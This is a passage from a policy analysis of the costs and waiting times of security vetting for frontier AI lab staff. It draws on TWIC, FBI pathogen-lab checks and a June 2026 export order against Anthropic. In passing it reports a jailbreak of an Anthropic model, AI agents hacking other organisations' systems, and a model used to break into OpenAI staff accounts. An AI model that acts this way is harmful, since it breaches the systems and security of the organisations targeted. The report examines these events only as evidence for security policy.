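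An AI scheme could charge fees too, but it would have far fewer people to share the fixed costs. TWIC costs about $70 million a year. If an AI scheme needed only a tenth of that for offices, computers and management, those costs would come to $700 a year for each of 10,000 people. The FBI's $266 would then be far too low. Using an existing agency's systems would avoid much of the fixed cost.

Human review seems to be a small part of what TSA pays for. The contract to run the Adjudication Center cost $7.2 million in the year to February 2014. The centre processed about 404,000 applications from port, airport and hazardous-cargo workers in 2012, which puts the contract at roughly $18 per application. Federal salaries would raise that figure. Enrolment, cards and computers probably account for most of the rest of the $118, though the two figures are from different years and only partly cover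 the same workers.

TSA says applicants without disqualifying factors generally receive a TWIC card in 7 to 10 business days. It aims to respond within 60 days, according to its *TWIC® FAQs*, although federal law gives it 30 days to respond to a first application.

Difficult cases have taken longer. WorkBoat's *TWIC application process experiencing delays* described waits of more than 75 days, mainly when TSA had to verify a criminal record or immigration status. Miller's *TWIC Cost Dips, But Delays Remain* reported a similar figure from TSA officials when the card cost $128. Both reports predate the current fee, so waits may be shorter now.

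A workforce with many foreign-born members would have more of these slow cases. Human reviewers handled about 42 per cent of TSA's applicants in 2013. If those applications took 75 days and the rest took 14, the average would be 40 days. If 70 per cent needed review, the average would be 57 days. Both averages are probably too high, because some reviewed cases finish quickly, but the gap between them shows why TSA's overall speed would be a poor forecast for AI labs.

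TSA's measures made its delays hard to see. Its contractor met a target of giving 95 per cent of cases an initial review within seven days, but TSA kept no record of how often applicants got an answer on time. Between October 2010 and January 2013, the number of new TWIC cases was above the permitted 1,500 61 per cent of the time. TSA called this a backlog, although the measure counted the cases in the queue rather than how long they had waited. GAO blamed faulty computer systems as well as the shortage of trained reviewers.

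**Enrolment.** Starting the programme was harder than running it. TSA issued only about 1,700 of the 75,000 cards it had planned for a trial, according to Computerwoche's *GAO wants more testing of ID program for port workers*. It then had to enrol an expected 750,000 workers across 3,500 facilities and 10,800 vessels. GAO told Congress that TSA had awarded a $70 million contract for the enrolment, which works out at about $93 per expected worker.

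A power failure at the government facility that processed the data delayed many cards. Marine Link's *GAO Reports on TWIC Challenges* (2009) put the estimated cost of recovery at $26 million. TSA extended opening hours and added some centres to handle the rush. According to TSA's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential*, by May 2009 workers could typically collect their cards one to four weeks after enrolling, and the call centre was receiving 4,000 calls a day.

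Planners also had trouble predicting the workload. There are now 2.3 million cardholders, three times as many as TSA first expected to enrol. Later growth and the card's other benefits, such as faster airport screening, may explain part of the difference. In 2012 the Adjudication Center's staffing plan assumed that a new regulation would double the center's work to a million cases a year by the end of fiscal 2014. Officials in the office that ran the vetting programmes had not seen the plan, and the manager responsible for airport workers thought the regulation would come later. Staffing plans for an AI scheme would depend on similar guesses about the law and the labs' hiring.

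**Enforcement.** TSA's $70 million leaves out the cost of checking that ports use the cards properly. The Coast Guard inspects about 3,400 facilities a year and recorded 83 TWIC violations between fiscal 2019 and 2024, some for letting people into secure areas without an escort. In July 2024 TSA moved the server holding its list of cancelled cards, and the Coast Guard's readers could no longer use the list. Inspectors were still checking cards by eye in May 2026, according to GAO. An AI lab's door locks and computer accounts would likewise need a working link to the list of approved people, or someone who lost approval could keep their access.

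In *TWIC Report to Congress*, the RAND-run Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center rated TWIC's fee structure and review times as appropriate but judged the programme's cost high.

### How much can one analyst finish today?

The main weakness of the staffing estimates is that they rely on a 2003 figure for output per analyst, and output may be different today. Two later figures allow a rough check.

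One estimate of staff capacity uses the FBI's current cost of $266 per SRA. If all of that paid for staff who each cost $100,000 to $150,000 a year, each employee would finish 376 to 564 SRAs a year, or 31 to 47 a month. Employees may be able to finish more, because the $266 may also cover computers and offices, and BRAG may not be fully busy.

At TSA's Adjudication Center, 55 people processed about 404,000 applications in a year, or about 612 a month each. If that total included applications that computers approved on their own, and people reviewed only 42 per cent of the total, each person reviewed about 257 a month.

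| Source of the figure | Cases per employee per month | Staff to check 10,000 people in six months |
|---|---|---|
| BRAG's stated capacity, November 2003 | 56–71 | 24–30 |
| FBI's cost per SRA, 2024 prices | 31–47 | 36–54 |
| TSA's Adjudication Center, 2012–13 | 257–612 | 3–7 |

TSA's reviewers had an easier job, because computers had already searched the records and, for airport workers, the reviewers looked only at immigration status. The quality of their decisions is also uncertain. The centre's accuracy rate for port and hazardous-cargo workers was about 99 per cent, but the errors it counted were mostly people wrongly found ineligible. More than 90 per cent of the decisions were approvals, and TSA checked only about 7 per cent of them. For protecting AI weights, wrongly approving a spy would be more dangerous than wrongly rejecting an applicant. BRAG's figures are therefore the safer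 basis for estimating the demands of an SRA-type check, while TSA's show how much labour automation might save.

This uncertainty hardly affects the budget, since even 54 employees would cost at most about $4 million for six months. It affects the wait much more if the government fixes the number of staff in advance. If each employee finished 31 cases a month, a team of 18 would finish 558, and the last of 10,000 applicants in a three-month rush would wait about 15 months. With 542 new cases then arriving each month, the queue would barely shrink. The same team could keep up with the rush if each employee finished 257 cases a month, for a total of 4,626.

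## What waiting for approval would cost the labs

New employees draw a salary while they wait for approval, even if they cannot yet do the job the lab hired them for. The lost work would probably cost the labs far more than the vetting would cost the government. A rough estimate needs four inputs:

cost = people who wait × days each person waits × daily pay × share of their work they cannot do

If a mandate covered 10,000 people, growth and turnover could bring 6,500 new hires in the first year. Suppose each costs the employer $2,000 a day and cannot do half of the job until approval arrives. With a wait of 45 days, the FBI's old target for a records check, the calculation is:

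6,500 × 45 × $2,000 × 0.5 = $292.5 million

A wait of 243 days, the recent contractor average for a top secret clearance, would cost the labs $1.58 billion. The government would spend about $1.7 million on records checks for these 6,500 people, or $41 million on top secret clearances.

Both waits are in calendar days, so pay must also be counted per calendar day. At $2,000 per calendar day, an employee costs $730,000 a year. If $2,000 were the cost of a working day, only about 32 of the 45 days and 174 of the 243 would count, and the totals would fall to $209 million and $1.13 billion.

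A lab could avoid paying idle new hires by postponing their start dates until they had approval. The new hires would then lose that income, and the lab would still go without their work.

### What a lab employee costs per day

Anthropic's accounts suggest that $2,000 a day is too low. The company spent $1.711 billion on personnel in its latest quarter, according to its share prospectus, as reported in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Divided among about 5,300 people over 92 days, that is about $3,500 per person per day. Stock accounted for an estimated $1.1 billion of the total. The rest, which covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to about $1,250 per person per day.

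Stock that vests while an employee waits for approval is a cost to shareholders. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that stock pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per worker a year, or $4,100 a day. OpenAI has dropped its rule that new employees must work for six months before any stock vests. Under the old rule, a new employee who waited 243 days would have earned no stock for most of that time.

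The $3,500 figure may still understate what Anthropic pays. At the end of June the company had $23.7 billion in stock awards that it had not yet recorded as an expense, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. But the 6,500 new cases include cloud administrators and outside evaluators, who probably earn less than Anthropic's staff. The table therefore uses all three rates.

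| Daily pay | Wait | 10% of work blocked | 50% blocked | 90% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,250 | 45 days | $37 million | $183 million | $329 million |
| $2,000 | 45 days | $59 million | $293 million | $527 million |
| $3,500 | 45 days | $102 million | $512 million | $921 million |
| $1,250 | 243 days | $197 million | $987 million | $1.8 billion |
| $2,000 | 243 days | $316 million | $1.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
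| $3,500 | 243 days | $553 million | $2.8 billion | $5.0 billion |

The share of work that is blocked affects the cost most. Raising it from 10 to 90 per cent multiplies the cost by 9, compared with 5.4 for the longer wait and 2.8 for the higher pay. It also has the least evidence behind it, because no lab appears to have published how much its new staff could do without sensitive access. An engineer hired to manage the storage that holds model weights might be able to do almost nothing while waiting, whereas one hired to build a customer app might be able to do nearly all of the job.

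At $3,500 a day with half the work blocked, a lab loses $1,750 for each day that one person waits. The Pentagon pays $6,240 for a top secret case, which is less than the lab loses in four days. If all 6,500 hires waited one day less, the labs would save about $11 million, enough to employ 76 vetting staff for a year at $150,000 each. But the vetting agency would have to pay those staff, even though the savings would go to the labs.

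These totals leave out people who already work at the labs. If all 10,000 of them applied over three months to a unit with the capacity of BRAG's temporary team in 2003, they would wait about 81 days on average. If the law barred them from half their work while they waited, the labs would lose about $1.4 billion, valuing each person's work at $3,500 a day. The labs would avoid this loss if the law let staff carry on with all their work until the decision.

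### Hiring times and model releases

Waiting for approval would cost a lab less if recruits could apply on accepting the job and wait while they worked out their notice elsewhere. With four weeks' notice, a 45-day wait would delay their work by only 17 days, and the total cost for 6,500 people would fall from $512 million to $193 million. A 243-day wait would still leave 215 days after the notice ended, so the saving would be proportionally small. Foreign recruits might not be able to use their notice period this way if they had to enter the country before applying, as they do for an SRA.

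None of the labs appears to publish how long it takes to fill a job, but Anthropic's growth gives an idea of its hiring pace. Its workforce rose from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, a net gain of almost 7 people a day. By Little's law, the average number of people waiting for approval equals the number who join the queue each day multiplied by the average wait in days. If every new employee needed approval, about 310 people would be waiting at any time with a 45-day wait, and about 1,660, nearly a third of the company's present staff, with a 243-day wait. Replacements for people who left would add to both numbers.

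AI companies also release new models more often than they used to. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. It does not name the tracker or explain which releases were counted. At the 2026 pace, a new employee who waited 45 days would miss roughly one release, and one who waited 243 days would miss about five. At the 2023 pace, the longer wait would have meant missing only one or two.

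The comparison exaggerates the harm somewhat. A lab develops several models at once, and the work on each can take much longer than the gap between launches. Some releases are also modest updates. Still, a project could easily end before an employee hired for it received clearance.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only people who take the job and wait, not candidates who go elsewhere. A researcher with several offers might choose a foreign lab or a company that the mandate did not cover. Moving to another covered lab would not avoid the wait, because the same queue would apply there.

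Researchers from China are the clearest example. Just Security cites figures showing that 72 per cent of AI researchers educated in China now work at US institutions, while the Chinese government actively recruits talent to China. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that policies restricting the flow of skilled workers could make it harder to recruit and keep staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Companies list many such risks in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence of how many people would leave.

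A rough comparison for the cost of waiting is the $100,000 fee the government already charges employers for certain new H-1B petitions (applications to hire skilled foreign workers). At $1,750 a day, a 45-day wait costs about $79,000 per person, less than the fee. A 243-day wait costs about $425,000, more than four times the fee. A lab that would pay the fee to hire someone might therefore also accept a 45-day wait, but a 243-day wait would be a much bigger deterrent.

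**Projects that depend on one person.** A team of 20 might need a storage engineer with access to the weights. If the engineer waits 45 days for approval and can do half the job in the meantime, the lab loses about $79,000 under the formula. If the wait also stops the other 20 from doing a quarter of their work, the lab loses a further $788,000. The loss would be smaller if the team found other useful work or someone who already had approval filled in.

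Computing capacity left idle while staff wait for approval could cost a lab more than their pay. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing, and that about half falls due by the end of 2030. Spread evenly from October 2026, that half comes to about $290 million a day. Leaving 1 per cent of that capacity unused for a day would waste $2.9 million, more than 800 times one employee's daily pay. In practice, a lab would usually use the machines for other work, such as serving customers.

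A company normally hires people because it expects their work to bring in more than they cost. Anthropic's revenue was $6.6 million per employee over the 12 months before its filing, or about $18,000 a day. Using that figure instead of $3,500 a day would raise the cost of a 45-day wait from $512 million to $2.6 billion. That estimate is too high, because much of the revenue comes from models and computers the company already has, and a typical new hire would not add $6.6 million a year.

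The formula also treats every day of work as equally valuable. New employees usually spend their first weeks learning the company's systems, so the first few days of a wait may cost little.

### What defence contractors' experience shows

Defence contractors have dealt with clearance delays for decades, but no published study appears to measure the cost in dollars. ClearanceJobs calls the 243-day and 197-day waits "mission delays" and describes qualified people who cannot do the jobs they were hired for. It does not estimate how much work is lost or how many candidates withdraw.

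A useful study would need company records of what people did while they waited. It could compare employees who had the same job but different waiting times, and count the hours each spent on training, other projects or nothing. That would measure the share of work that was blocked. The result might not transfer directly to AI labs, because a contractor's project may be classified from start to finish, while a lab has public products and older models that new staff could work on.

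### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the federal government used export controls, rather than vetting, to cut off a frontier lab's foreign employees from two of the lab's models. The case is the closest example of what happens when staff lose access.

Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, on 9 June. The company had restricted access to Mythos 5, the more capable model, because of its hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release of its latest models (*Scoop*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received its approval.

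On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including people in the United States and its own staff. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

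Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export control expert said it was the first time the department had used this power under a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Other experts questioned whether the law applied, because customers use the models remotely and Anthropic does not normally export them.

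Anthropic disputed the decision but complied. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the jailbreak it had reviewed exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including US citizens. Its other models stayed available.

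The controls ended in two steps. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its foreign employees, and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, without a licence. Foreign staff had therefore been barred from Mythos 5 for 14 days. The controls on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

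Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much work Anthropic's employees lost. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the company's prospectus mentions the June restrictions and warns that similar action could cause "significant reputational harm", but the article gives no loss figure. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 per cent over three months in the third quarter, but thezvi attributes this mainly to weaker models and stronger competition, and the June order had ended before the quarter began.

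Some people also predicted wider damage. AI critic Gary Marcus expected the order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at US labs to return to China, according to Fortune (2026). One person interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that broad limits on foreign staff could divide teams and slow the repair of security flaws. Neither prediction includes figures on departures or delays.

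The formula gives a very rough idea of the lost work. The number of foreign nationals at Anthropic is not public, but Hindustan Times cites a count of 219 people approved for H-1B visas at the company between fiscal 2021 and 2026. Some of them may have left, and the count excludes permanent residents and people on other visas. For a high estimate, suppose 40 per cent of a workforce of 5,300, or 2,120 people, were foreign nationals.

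| Foreign employees | 10% of work blocked for 14 days | 50% blocked for 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 219 | $1.1 million | $5.4 million |
| 2,120 | $10.4 million | $51.9 million |

Even the largest of these figures is less than half of Anthropic's average daily revenue, which was about $121 million in the first nine months of 2026. The 10 per cent column is probably more accurate for most staff, because they could still use every other Anthropic model. Researchers working on the two banned models may have lost much more.

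Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait in a vetting queue, where people apply at different times and get their own decisions. In June, however, everyone lost access at once. Foreign employees then regained Mythos 5 together, without individual checks, so a larger vetting staff would have made no difference. According to Tom's Hardware, a new safety filter ended the standoff by blocking the technique Amazon had found, after a Commerce Department centre had reviewed the safeguards.

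If the order had lasted, applications could have formed a queue, because the first letter required individual licences, which the department would have had to decide one at a time. The 14 days therefore don't indicate how long those decisions would have taken.

A predictable wait is also easier to manage than a sudden ban. A lab that knows approval takes 45 days can recruit earlier and plan other work for the first weeks. Anthropic had no such warning in June, and the people affected were in the middle of projects.

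The threat of another cut-off may matter more than the 14 days. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether, The Information reported, as cited by Just Security, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after the industry objected. Just Security recommends vetting partly because it would let the government approve foreign employees individually rather than exclude them all.

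### Why the delay might cost little

Applying strict checks only to the few most sensitive jobs, as Just Security recommends, would cut the cost sharply. About 1,300 of the 6,500 new hires would have access to the weights. If each lost day of work costs $3,500, and these hires wait 243 days for a top secret clearance with half their work blocked, the delay would cost $553 million. The other 5,200 would add $82 million if they waited 45 days for a records check with a tenth of their work blocked. The total of $635 million is less than a quarter of the $2.8 billion it would cost if all 6,500 waited 243 days with half their work blocked.

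Isolating the weights, as Thiergart and colleagues propose, would also reduce the share of work that is blocked, because fewer researchers would need the highest approval before they start.

OpenAI has already given up a lot of ordinary work for security. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, NDTV reported, citing a person familiar with the matter. But Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. A mandate covering every US lab would ease the pressure between them, since none could gain an advantage by skipping the checks, but foreign labs could still move ahead.

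Some people would welcome a slower pace. On 4 June Anthropic urged leading labs to consider a coordinated pause, according to R&D World. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down after repeated reports of AI agents hacking into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). If they are right about the danger, some of the delay that hurts the labs would benefit everyone else.

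But a vetting queue would be a poor way to get that gain. Amodei wants the industry to slow down together, and Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone. A queue would slow whichever teams happened to be hiring, including those that test models for dangerous abilities or protect the weights from theft. It would also do little to slow the work AI agents already do, and a lab waiting for approval of new engineers would have a reason to give its agents more work.

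## Ways to shorten the wait and what each gives up

The quickest way to cut the cost of a wait is to let people work while they wait. Other remedies reduce the number of cases, spread them out or move the work from the government to the labs. All of these options add some risk. The case of the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 is a rough test of how much protection the slower checks would provide.

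### Starting work before the decision

On 3 November 2003, nine days before the approval deadline, the regulators of select agents amended their rules to allow provisional access, which let people start before they were approved. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, workers qualified if they met the other federal requirements and submitted a complete application to BRAG by the deadline. The rule covered 2,947 people and excluded the 908 whose applications were incomplete, which gave laboratories a reason to chase missing documents.

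BRAG then expected to finish 500 cases a month, so those 2,947 would have taken almost six months, with an average wait of about three. Provisional access could therefore have saved the laboratories up to 260,000 person-days of work with select agents. The risk was that some of these people would later fail the check. By the end of 2004, BRAG had restricted 72 of the 11,902 people it had ruled on. At that rate, about 18 of the 2,947 would have handled pathogens for weeks or months before the FBI barred them. The inspectors reported no misuse of the access, but they did not investigate that question.

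The federal personnel system now routinely does the same thing. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers who undergo vetting start work on a preliminary determination. Officials make this determination from partial evidence, such as a clean form, fingerprints and the record checks most likely to reveal problems. The estimate is weak, because only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter and the council has little ability to audit them. It also combines low-risk and top secret jobs, so it does not show how many people in the most sensitive posts start early.

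By the end of fiscal 2028, agencies must make these early decisions within 45 days for most high-risk cases and 25 days for moderate-risk ones. A new AI lab employee who started after 45 days would start 198 days sooner than if they had waited the 243-day contractor average for a top secret clearance. If 80 per cent of hires started after 45 days and the rest waited for the final decision, the average wait would be 85 days. Assuming a full day's work is valued at $3,500 and half of it is blocked during the wait, the cost of delay for 6,500 hires would fall from $2.8 billion to about $960 million.

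The risk of letting new employees start before the full check is finished depends on what they can access. Someone needs access only once to steal a model's weights, and dismissing them after they fail the check would not get the copy back. Early starts are therefore better suited to people who use unreleased models than to people who can copy the files. A lab could have a new storage engineer work beside an approved colleague until the check is finished, though this would take up some of the colleague's time.

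### Fewer people with weight access

If the five labs and their cloud providers cut the number of people who can copy weights from 2,000 to 1,000, the government would avoid 1,000 top secret investigations in the first wave, saving $6.2 million. With 50 per cent growth and 15 per cent turnover, it would avoid another 650 in the first year. Those 650 hires could start after a 45-day records check instead of a 243-day clearance.

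Unlike vetting, narrower access also protects against outsiders, because an intruder gains less by stealing an account. In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees, NDTV reported. They reached some internal systems, including the shared store that holds most of OpenAI's code. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal chat, though the company said the intruder saw only channels open to all staff. Background checks on employees would have made no difference in either case.

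Limiting direct access to the weights makes research harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open culture, partly to attract staff and partly because people get ideas from each other's work. Researchers without direct access must use approved tools and may have to ask someone else to change them. Having fewer custodians also gives a foreign intelligence service a shorter list of people to bribe or threaten.

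A lab could also reduce the number of staff who need vetting only on paper, by declaring that engineers have no access to the files while leaving them a way to reach them. An inspector would have to test the systems to find this, because a list of job titles would not reveal it.

### Staggered deadlines and complete forms

In 2003 everyone's application was due on the same day, and only 11 per cent arrived on time. A law for AI labs could give each group of staff its own filing date, so that applications come in no faster than the vetting unit can finish them.

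Suppose the unit finishes 1,200 cases a month, as BRAG claimed its 18 temporary staff could, and 542 new hires apply each month. That leaves capacity to vet 658 people a month who are already in their jobs. The 2,000 with access to model weights could go first and would take about three months. The other 8,000 would take another year.

Staggering application dates shortens the wait for new hires but does not finish the vetting any sooner. When 10,000 people apply within three months, an engineer hired in the sixth month waits almost four months behind them. With staggered dates there is no long queue, so the same engineer waits only as long as the check takes. But existing staff must be allowed to keep working until their turn comes, which for some would be 15 months away. A spy already inside a lab could also keep working until then, unless he or she was in the first group.

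Submitting forms with fewer errors would shorten the wait with almost no security risk. In the surge calculation, cutting the share of incomplete files from 41 to 13 per cent shortened the last applicant's wait from 7.0 months to 5.9. Many of the errors are trivial, and the FBI lists missing initials on a page, fingerprint cards that only one person has signed, and applicants who give nicknames. If a lab spent an hour checking each form, 10,000 forms would take six people about a year.

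An online form could catch blank answers automatically. In 2024 the FBI planned to let applicants sign electronically through a new system and eventually to accept electronic fingerprints.

BRAG told the inspectors that removing a step had also reduced processing times, but the inspectors give no figure. Applicants originally sent their forms to the regulators, who forwarded them to the FBI. From August 2004, applicants sent the forms directly to the FBI.

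### Approval that moves with the worker

An engineer who moves from one lab to another has already passed the check, so repeating it adds delay but little information. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes up to two days to accept a vetted worker who moves within the defence department to a job at the same or a lower level. The council does not yet measure moves between other agencies.

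In the 10,000-person scenario, perhaps 500 of the 1,500 people who leave each year would join another covered lab. Cutting each person's wait from 45 days to 2 would save the labs 21,500 person-days a year. If each would otherwise have waited 243 days for a clearance, the labs would save 120,500.

If an engineer's approval carries over to a second lab, any mistake in it carries over too. The second lab relies on a decision it did not make and may never learn why the engineer left the first one. A shared register would need to record open concerns as well as approvals, but an unproven suspicion could then stop someone from working anywhere in the industry.

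Approval is harder to transfer from one kind of vetting to another. In 2003 the Pentagon asked the FBI to waive the SRA for 400 staff who held security clearances, and the FBI refused on legal grounds. The inspectors' comparison of the two checks suggests that refusing also made practical sense.

| Only the SRA searched | Only the top secret investigation covered |
|---|---|
| Classified FBI files | Credit, education and past employers |
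| The terrorist-tracking database | Past homes and local police records |
| Detailed immigration status | Interviews with the applicant and spouse |
| Veterans' mental health records | Personal and professional references |
| State Department watch list and visa files | Earlier background investigations |

At least in 2005, a security clearance and a security risk assessment (SRA) each included searches that the other lacked. But the Pentagon was right that much of the work overlapped, since both searched criminal records and fingerprints. Congress could let cleared lab staff take a shorter check that covers only the missing databases. This would save the government little work, because 400 full SRAs took the permanent team at the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) less than a month. Applicants would benefit more, because someone who has already passed a long investigation could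 reasonably get provisional access while an analyst runs the remaining searches.

### Continuous vetting instead of renewals

Continuous vetting helps later by removing renewals from the queue, but it does nothing for someone waiting for a first decision. With 50 per cent annual growth, the 10,000-person scenario produces 6,141 renewals in its third year, about 30 per cent of all cases.

Continuous vetting replaces periodic renewals with alerts. At the council's rate of 1.13 alerts requiring action per 100 people each quarter, 10,000 people would produce about 450 a year, compared with roughly 3,300 renewals under a three-year term. An alert can take much more work than a clean renewal, because someone has to find out what happened. Continuous vetting also costs slightly more: covering 10,000 people at DCSA's annual charge of $94.80 each costs $948,000, while 3,300 renewals at the FBI's $266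 cost about $880,000. For an SRA-type check, it offers earlier warning and a shorter queue.

The waiting also shifts to the resolution of alerts, where it is less visible. If each alert took 60 days to resolve, about 74 of the 10,000 people would have one open at any time, and a lab might have to keep each of them away from sensitive work. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors told DCSA that investigators sometimes contact an employee about an alert without involving the company's security officer. The officer usually knows whether the person still works there and how to reach them, so involving the officer earlier could save time at little risk.

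Automated checks can miss what a renewal might catch. The FBI's monitoring service notifies BRAG of an arrest, and agencies can add warrants and court outcomes, but it would not detect a new friendship with a foreign official. A renewal form at least makes the employee answer questions again, and a lie on it can be grounds for dismissal. The council expects a fuller version of continuous vetting in fiscal 2028, but that depends on DCSA's delayed computer system.

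### Employer vetting with a government records check

In the US, nuclear plant operators share vetting with the government. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, the company that runs a plant decides who may enter its protected areas without an escort. The company checks each applicant's identity, work history, credit and references, and arranges a psychological assessment. It also sends fingerprints through the commission to the FBI, which returns any criminal record. Supervisors then watch approved workers for worrying changes in behaviour.

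AI labs would have to supply the interviewers, leaving the government with the smaller job of checking records. Checking records for 10,000 people in six months would take 24 to 30 staff, while investigating all of them at top secret level would take roughly 800 to 1,200. At the output that DCSA's prices imply, investigating 2,000 people with access to model weights would take 80 to 120 people for a year. The Straits Times reports that most counter-intelligence salaries at AI firms range from $200,000 to $500,000. Even at the bottom of that range, the labs would spend $16 million to $24 million, compared with $12.5 million at DCSA's price.

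Labs might prefer to run their own vetting. Under government vetting, an agency pays for extra staff, while the labs benefit from the shorter wait. A lab that runs its own vetting can hire another investigator whenever the delay avoided would cost more than the investigator's salary.

The same incentive is the main risk, because a manager who needs an engineer this month has a reason to overlook a doubtful answer. Experience with pathogen laboratories suggests that voluntary checks would be uneven. Before the 2002 law, about 80 per cent of laboratories owned by research institutes and companies checked staff who handled select agents, but fewer than 20 per cent of state and university laboratories did, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. A mandate would need a minimum standard, and government auditors could re-examine a sample of approvals.

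California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act is another problem because it lets workers request a copy of a report that an employer buys from an outside investigator. Just Security describes two ways around this. The government could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Both would speed up vetting, but a researcher who lost a job over a mistaken report might never see it. A fair scheme would therefore need an appeal to someone who could read the file. A lab could also use its own investigators instead of buying reports, but other state privacy rules might still apply.

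### Whom the records check refuses

Most of these remedies let people start before a check or replace a slow check with a faster one. How much that gives up depends on whom the checks stop. In 2024 BRAG restricted 18 people, while the regulators granted 4,210 approvals. According to the FBI, BRAG restricted 500 people in 88,536 assessments, or one in 177, from the start of the programme to July 2024.

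The grounds are more informative than the totals. The figures through 2004 come from the inspectors, and those for 2024 come from the Federal Select Agent Program.

| Ground for restriction | April 2003 to end of 2004 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Felony conviction | 53 | 6 |
| Unlawful immigration status | 7 | 7 |
| Fugitive from justice | 4 | 0 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 | 3 |
| Mental health ground | 3 | 1 |
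| Under indictment | 2 | 1 |
| Agent of a foreign power | 1 | 0 |
| Dishonourable discharge | 1 | 0 |
| Terrorism | 0 | 0 |

The first column adds up to 74 because BRAG restricted some of the 72 people on more than one ground. Across both periods, only one of the 90 people failed as a suspected foreign agent. If 10,000 people at AI labs started work before their records checks, most of the 43 to 61 expected refusals would be for convictions or immigration problems, which account for 73 of the 92 grounds in the table.

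A check can be useful even if it refuses few people, because those who know they would fail may never apply, and an employer may drop a weak candidate before filing. A low refusal rate also does not prove that the approved people are safe, since a spy with a clean record can be approved.

AI labs might see more refusals than pathogen laboratories. The FBI says it can restrict anyone who has used marijuana within the past year, even where state law permits it. Most frontier labs are in California, where recreational use is legal. A mandate that copied the SRA's grounds for refusal could therefore exclude engineers for a reason that has little to do with espionage.

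### Which check could have flagged Abdulrahman Alfozan?

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of hiding the recorder at OpenAI, joined the company in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting conversations, and the complaint does not allege spying (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). A judge later released him on a $1 million bond (The National, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). His trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

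Prosecutors say a former OpenAI engineer's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. They also allege he was in contact with Saudi officials, including the communications minister, in August and September 2026. These claims come from Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. His lawyers say the government has produced no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence, and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. One judge doubted whether he should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi Arabian authorities*.

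The case is still useful for testing the checks, because asking what each would have examined does not require assuming that he is guilty.

| Check | What it would have examined | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| SRA at hiring | Criminal, immigration and intelligence records | Approval |
| Security clearance | Citizenship, before anything else | Ineligible |
| Review of foreign contacts at hiring | Business and personal ties to Saudi Arabia | Further questions |
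| Automated alerts after hiring | New arrests and similar records | No alert |
| Duty to report foreign contacts | The alleged contacts of August and September 2026 | A flag only if he reported them |
| Monitoring inside the company | Searches, room access and hidden devices | A flag |

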